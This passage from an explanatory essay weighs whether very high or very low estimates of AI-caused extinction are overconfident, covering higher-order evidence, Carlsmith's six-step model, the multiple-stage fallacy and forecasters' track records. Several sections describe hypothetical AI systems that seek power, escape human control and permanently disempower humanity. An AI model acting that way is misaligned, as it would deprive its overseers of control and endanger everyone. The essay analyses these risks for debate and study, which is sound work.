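Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects to the whole approach. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains, if the gauge readings logically guarantee that there is enough fuel, they still guarantee it after the warning. A rule requiring the pilot to doubt this makes her reject something her evidence proves. Adding an exception for impaired pilots doesn't help, because a pilot can also doubt whether she has applied the exception correctly, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson conclude that the pilot should keep the two questions separate, staying confident about the fuel because the gauges support it while also doubting that she read them properly.

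That leaves the pilot thinking, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show it", which is an odd basis for flying passengers across an ocean. Horowitz also objects that after many such flights, the pilot could count every conclusion she had reached as correct and infer from this perfect record that thin air doesn't affect her.

Other philosophers think the pilot should ignore the warning altogether. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, shows that the usual way of justifying rules of belief, by their expected accuracy, supports this view. One reason is that a perfect reasoner would only lose accuracy by listening to such warnings. But real pilots make mistakes and usually can't tell when they have, so ignoring warnings is poor advice for them.

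The most recent defense of self-doubt, Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026), makes the smaller claim that rational confidence should "appropriately reflect" evidence of your own fallibility. Christensen deliberately doesn't turn this into an exact rule. In his example, a student is 95% sure of her answer to a famous puzzle in decision theory, then drops to 75% when she learns that a little over 70% of specialists agree with her and more than 20% disagree. The principle is itself controversial, so by its own standard nobody should be very confident of it. Christensen accepts this and argues that it can be rational to follow the principle while doubting it.

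### No reliability figure for AI

The pilot could change her credence to 50% because ground control gave her a figure from other pilots doing the same sort of calculation at the same altitude, but nobody can give Ana or Ben a figure like that.

A general reliability figure would also produce strange results. Schoenfield defines your judgment as whichever answer you think more likely, and your reliability as the probability that this answer is right. Ben, who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and someone who puts it at 10% both judge that humanity will survive. If each is 90% reliable, both should end up at 10%, even though Ben's initial estimate was a hundred times lower. To avoid this, you would need a separate reliability figure for judgments as confident as Ben's on questions like this one.

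If Ana estimates her reliability herself, she has to set aside the reasoning in doubt. This is easy for an arithmetic problem. But her view of AI draws on what she thinks about intelligence, politics, companies and human nature, and if she sets all of that aside, she may have nothing left to judge herself by. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that in such cases the question "How reliable am I?" may have no answer.

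Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two rules. Under one, Ana must lower her confidence unless she has independent reason to trust her judgment. This could make her a skeptic about almost everything. Under the other, she needs to lower it only as far as she has independent reason to think she is mistaken. Calibration studies and Ben's disagreement give her some reason to think so, but she can't tell from them how strong that reason is.

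She doesn't need to know exactly how reliable she is. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends a formula for correcting a belief to cases where the evidence about the believer's reliability is uncertain. She could average several possible figures, as she could for the chance that her argument fails, but she would have to justify each figure and its weight. Using 50% because she has no figure would bring back the even split between extinction and survival, which has no better support here than it had as an anchor.

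### Giving a range

Someone who can't justify a number might give a range instead, say 0.1% to 20%. In the literature on imprecise probabilities, such a range means that the evidence doesn't favor any one number in it over the others, not that the true value probably lies inside it. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, discusses a different view, in which the evidence permits any credence within a range but each person still holds an exact one.

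A range can be enough for a decision. If delaying AI would remove the risk but lead to 5 million deaths, the delay is worthwhile at any probability between 0.1% and 20%. If it would lead to 50 million deaths, the delay is worthwhile only above 0.6%, which falls inside the range, so the person needs another rule to decide. They could prepare for the worst case and act as if the risk were 20%, or hope for the best and act as if it were 0.1%.

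The ends of the range also need defending. There is no obvious reason to stop at 20% rather than 40%, and a range of 0% to 100% makes it impossible to learn from evidence. When new evidence is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, a range of 0.1% to 20% becomes about 1% to 71%. A range of 0% to 100% stays the same, because no evidence can move either end.

### Keeping the numbers out of policy

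In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that published estimates of the chance of human extinction by AI are guesses. They say a forecaster can justify a probability using past cases, a reliable model or personal judgment. Astronomers can use the first two for asteroid strikes, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is available for extinction by AI. They ask how you would react if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. You would want to see their evidence, and a good record of forecasting elections wouldn't be a substitute.

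Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is political legitimacy. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it takes something from people who would have benefited, and it owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept. A 10% estimate from forecasters doesn't meet that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in research or private decisions. They also concede that evidence of an existential risk is bound to be somewhat speculative, and that by the time it is concrete it may be too late.

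Exaggeration of small risks can be detected, given enough questions about rare events, so part of their case is too strong. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They say that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, which would make the exaggeration undetectable in practice. But their two forecasters judge different events. A rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough if both judged the same events, and about a thousand if those events all had true probabilities below 1%. Their broader objection still stands, because a good record on such questions might not carry over to extinction.

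They also suggest that an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of their range under the logarithmic score, because it penalizes underestimates so heavily. This is right for a forecaster who wants to protect against the worst expected score, but one who wants the best expected score should still report their average estimate.

Harford, writing in October 2026, worries less about whether the estimates are accurate than about whether they are useful. People often make forecasts as small talk or to get attention. Even a correct forecast may not help. Harford's example is a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes, laptops or game consoles. He doubts that trading estimates of doom is a good way to start the serious conversations about AI, including the one about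 how to stop it from killing everyone. He does see some value in forecasting smaller disasters, which we can observe and which may help us understand larger ones.

### Not knowing is not the same as being safe

In 2023 Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to inferring "it will be fine" from "we cannot know what will happen". People can make this mistake once they have given up on estimating probabilities. If a huge alien spaceship were approaching Earth, we would not know what its crew wanted, but nobody would find that reassuring.

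Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy, since they say only that the estimates shouldn't guide policy. But governments still have to choose between acting and doing nothing. Suppose a limit on open models would do as much harm as a million deaths and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If only expected deaths matter, the limit is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.125%. A government that judges by expected deaths alone and rejects the limit is treating the risk as lower than that, even if it never states a number.

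A government could also reject the limit as illegitimate, without taking a view on the risk. That is a serious reason, but people who fear AI can also ask the government to justify doing nothing, since they would bear the risk. Those who want to use probabilities must concede, in turn, that the government may not need a precise estimate. The decision depends only on whether the risk is above or below 0.125%, so a government convinced that it is above 1% does not need to choose between 5% and 50%.

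### What self-doubt can limit

Self-doubt does put some limits on Ana and Ben. Suppose Ana treats her own conviction as evidence, but admits that even if AI were not going to cause extinction, there is a 10% chance she would be just as convinced that it will. By Bayes' rule, her conviction can then multiply the odds of extinction by at most ten, so to reach 99% she must have had other grounds for at least 91%. If Ben likewise admits a 10% chance that he would be just as convinced of survival even if extinction were coming, his conviction can divide the odds by at most ten. To reach 0.1%, he must have had other grounds for about 1% or less.

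| Probability before counting their convictions | Highest Ana can go | Lowest Ben can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 91% | 9.1% |

Ana cannot keep her 99% in any row, and Ben can keep his 0.1% only in the first. If either thinks a mistaken conviction is less likely than 10%, the limits widen. But even if they agree on 10%, they still need evidence about AI to choose a row.

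## How holders of extreme estimates answer the charge of overconfidence

People with extreme estimates of AI risk argue that the evidence about AI is lopsided, and that moving toward the middle would mean ignoring it. They seldom defend their estimates by claiming to be well calibrated.

### The case for near-certain catastrophe

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an answer on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a reader who has heard hopeful and frightening stories about AI, and so settles on a "medium-sized probability" of catastrophe. They reply with the example of a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One author could write hundreds of stories in which this happens and another hundreds in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't justify a medium-sized probability. The prediction is so specific that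 it will fail unless powerful forces make it come true.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that surviving superintelligence is a similarly narrow target. They argue that current methods give developers very little control over what an AI will aim for, and that most of the many things it could aim for are bad for us. Each hopeful story, such as one in which the AI finds humans fascinating, needs events to follow one particular path, while any of many paths would lead to catastrophe. So they can be confident that catastrophe will happen while being unsure how. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes this prediction as the "one easy call" about a technology whose next few years are hard to imagine.

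They don't claim to be certain. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. They also say that a 50% chance of extinction would more than justify an aggressive international response, so their case for that policy doesn't depend on an estimate as high as 99%.

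An outcome that makes up a small share of the possibilities is unlikely only if nobody can steer toward it. Hardly any of the ways to arrange an airliner's parts would produce something that flies, yet factories build airliners. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by making an exception for outcomes that powerful forces are trying to achieve, so their case depends on developers being unable to steer AI toward a good outcome. According to Lawfare's review, their book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If each question independently had a 10% chance of an answer that prevents catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be about 73%.

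### The case for near-zero risk

LeCun put the chance of doom below 0.01% in 2024. In September 2026, Scribner reported that LeCun considered any figure a wild guess but thought doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His best-known argument appears in a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI, which never had to evolve, won't have them unless somebody builds them in.

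If LeCun is right, an AI takeover requires at least one very unlikely condition. Other skeptics multiply the probabilities of several conditions. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog split the path to doom into five stages and estimated a chance of about 2% that AI will kill everyone or take control of the world from humans. Ben could get a much lower number in the same way. Suppose that for AI to cause extinction, someone must build AI far more capable than people, it must want power, it must escape control, it must be able to kill everyone, and nobody must stop it in time. If Ben gives each condition a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the total is about 0.1%, even though none of his individual estimates sounds overconfident.

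Skeptics also argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something unprecedented. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology should start at zero. No evidence can move an estimate of exactly zero, so it makes more sense to start very low and require strong evidence for going higher.

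A reader of the forum post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* noted that the same charge could be made against optimists. One could say that anybody who gives humanity more than a 50% chance of surviving the next 50 years seems overconfident, because any plan for survival has many ways to fail. The reader didn't endorse this view, but pointed out that the choice of baseline largely decides the argument. A burden of proof lets a court settle a case that neither side has proved, but assigning it to Ana doesn't give Ben the probability he needs.

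### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked through the chain in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at Open Philanthropy. He argues that an AI that plans toward almost any goal could have a reason to gain power, because power would help it reach the goal, so it would not need an evolved drive to dominate. He then estimates the chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, whether or not it kills everyone.

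The AI outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands how power works. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Soares reviewed the report and gave his own rough probabilities for the same steps.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
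| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
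| All six | 5% | 69% |

Most of the gap between Soares's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the third and fifth steps. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's numbers for those two steps alone, his total would fall from 69% to 13%.

Carlsmith didn't have much faith in his 5% estimate. When he tried low and high values for the six steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the steps. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* still objected that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". Critics can call almost any estimate overconfident by restating it as the probability of the opposite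 outcome.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares mainly objects that Carlsmith's method makes low answers almost automatic. Soares argues that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Multiplying those probabilities yields about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject.

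Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, named this error and blamed it for the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

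An invented example shows how multiplying the stages as if they were independent can mislead. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 40% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as Silver supposed. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, not the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances, because each success makes it more likely that he is strong. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 72%. Silver may still have been right to start low, as the Alignment Forum's entry on the fallacy allows, and his mistake was more likely in how he judged the late stages.

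Similarly, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's incentives to prevent it, safeguards probably work badly, and the next step is more likely than it looks today. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his fifth probability for this reason.

The fallacy also exposes a problem with the advice to avoid extreme probabilities. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who refuses to give high probabilities to individual steps can drive the probability of anything toward zero by adding steps. Suppose someone, out of humility, never gives a step more than a 90% chance. If they divide catastrophe into seven steps, they can give it at most a 48% chance, and the same limit applies to survival if they divide that into seven steps. Since one or the other has to happen, the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they can't add up to more than 96%.

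Multiplying is still valid as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends a model that Yudkowsky had criticized. Kaufman had built it to estimate the probability that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He had wanted to find that it would, and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He thinks going through the steps makes people notice obstacles they would otherwise overlook.

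Carlsmith answers that some claims really do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He also reduced his own argument to three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weaker support than it seems, because he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. Soares got 77% from the three-step version and 69% from the six-step one, so splitting the argument into more steps lowered even his estimate a little. Erik Jenner thinks that a model like Carlsmith's tends to give low results, but that someone who knows this and chooses the probabilities carefully can still get reasonable ones.

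### One event, two descriptions

Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe a conjunction, in which every step must happen, so humanity survives if any one step fails. Soares gave an example in which survival is the conjunction. In it, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and a competent research community takes the danger seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Had the same probabilities been assigned to three steps required for catastrophe, the result would have been a 22.5% chance of catastrophe.

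Soares said these weren't his own probabilities. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive, which is far from certain. If people would still have a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition was missing, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

TFD, an anonymous forum writer, similarly argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that people can exaggerate the chance of an outcome by listing many ways it could happen and overestimating the chance of each. Often they give no numbers and say only that "the case for X is disjunctive".

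The table shows how confident Ana and Ben would have to be about each item if extinction had five requirements, and if survival did.

| | Ana (99% extinction) | Ben (0.1% extinction) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction requires five things to go wrong | 99.8% for each | 25% for each |
| Survival requires five things to go right | 40% for each | 99.98% for each |

Ana looks fanatical and Ben looks moderate on the first list, but the reverse is true on the second. Carlsmith noticed that many people consider it a virtue to be skeptical of any claim they are presented with, and he rewrote his argument as a case for survival partly to counter this. A person with that habit would doubt catastrophe when given the first list and survival when given the second.

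The first list is more natural if AI is safe by default and several things must go wrong to cause a disaster, and the second is more natural if AI is dangerous by default and several things must go right to prevent one. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* favors something closer to the second, because getting past 2070 without a disaster doesn't mean disaster has become very unlikely.

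### Track records

Critics of Yudkowsky often bring up his old forecasts. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that others should defer less to Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk. Among other evidence, he cited a 2001 forecast in which Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Guardian's reviewer accepts that someone who has repeatedly predicted doom can still be right. Yudkowsky's record is therefore a good reason not to adopt Ana's 99% just because he says something similar, but it doesn't refute his argument.

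A list of failed predictions also leaves out the successful ones. In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano gave less than 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, which is a small point in his favor, but the forecast concerned what AI can do rather than whether it will kill anyone.

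People who expected slow progress have also made wrong predictions. LeCun said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Little more than a year later, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The Olympiad result came more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 had expected, and it surprised superforecasters even more than it surprised experts. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) thinks that many people who are now very confident in their opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier, and badly wrong.

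LeCun's mistake about tables is a reason to doubt his claims about what AI won't be able to do. It counts less against his argument that AI won't want to dominate anyone, which is a different claim. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is closer to his current view, since both predict that a new technology will kill everyone. But he made the forecast at about age 20 and has since changed his mind about a lot.

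### Who studies the question and who answers the surveys

Ana could say that people who study AI risk for a living are much more worried than the public, but worried people are more likely to choose that work. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI are also his friends and colleagues, that they are "heavily selected" for concern, and that he is too. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it difficult.

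Selection can create large differences between groups' estimates even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 people study the question for a month, and 200 of them put the risk at 30% while 800 put it at 1%, for an average of 6.8%. If half of the first group and one in a hundred of the second take jobs in AI safety, a survey of them would give an average of 28%. If one in fifty of the first group and one in ten of the second take jobs building AI, a survey of them would give 2.4%.

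An audience's estimates can differ widely from those of other groups. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about the book at Harvard in March 2026. They asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median on arrival was about 50%, compared with 5% among researchers in the 2023 survey. The researchers' question had no such condition, which may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are also not typical.

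After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median rose to about 70%. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show much, but newcomers' confidence after one persuasive evening is poor evidence for Ana.

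Ben can't simply rely on AI researchers for an unbiased answer. Kestin and Soares note that people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in building it, although those who do build it may also understand the technical difficulties better. Others avoid the subject. Gowers put off reading about it partly because he feared he would come to believe the risk was large and feel obliged to act. He says that until recently his objections were the kind that come to mind first and that people in the field had answered long ago. A low estimate from someone in that position may be right, but Ben can't learn much from it about how well a low estimate holds up against those answers.

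### What Ana and Ben would each have to show

Even if Ana, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that people who feel this sure are often wrong, Ana has a problem that the other two don't. Their argument is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and they believe humanity can choose not to build it. Ana's 99% has to account for the possibility that nobody builds it by the end of 2100. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that a treaty, a war or a technical obstacle will prevent superintelligence until then, their argument can't justify an estimate above 95%, even if it is completely sound.

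Ana has one percentage point to divide among all the ways people might survive. Perhaps nobody builds superintelligence, or its makers learn to control it. It might take over but leave some people alive, or a smaller disaster might frighten governments into banning it. If she divides the point equally, each of these gets a quarter of 1%. Soares's own rough numbers left a 15% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would not be feasible by 2070, and most of his hope rested on that chance. Ana would have to explain why it nearly disappears over the following 30 years, and why the other outcomes are so unlikely. She could more easily defend 99% as a conditional estimate, but then it could no longer be her answer to the original question.

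Ben's 0.1% has to cover every route to extinction. To get there from Carlsmith's 5.1%, he has to divide by about 51. He could do this at a single step, for instance by lowering the chance that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 0.8%. LeCun's argument might persuade him to do that, but he would have to be more than 99% sure the argument is right. He could instead cut all six of Carlsmith's numbers roughly in half, which requires no extreme claim about any one step. He would then have to show that he made each estimate by imagining that the earlier steps had come true, rather than just giving a skeptical-sounding number six times.

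Ben's question is also narrower than Carlsmith's, because people could permanently lose power without dying out. Carlsmith's first five steps give a 5.4% chance of that loss. Ben could accept all five and still keep his 0.1% estimate if an AI that took control would wipe out humanity less than 2% of the time. He would need a reason to expect a system that had just taken power against people's wishes to spare them that often. He would also have to address the scenarios that Carlsmith's steps leave out, for which Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two. If extinction made up just a tenth of one point, that would equal Ben's entire estimate.
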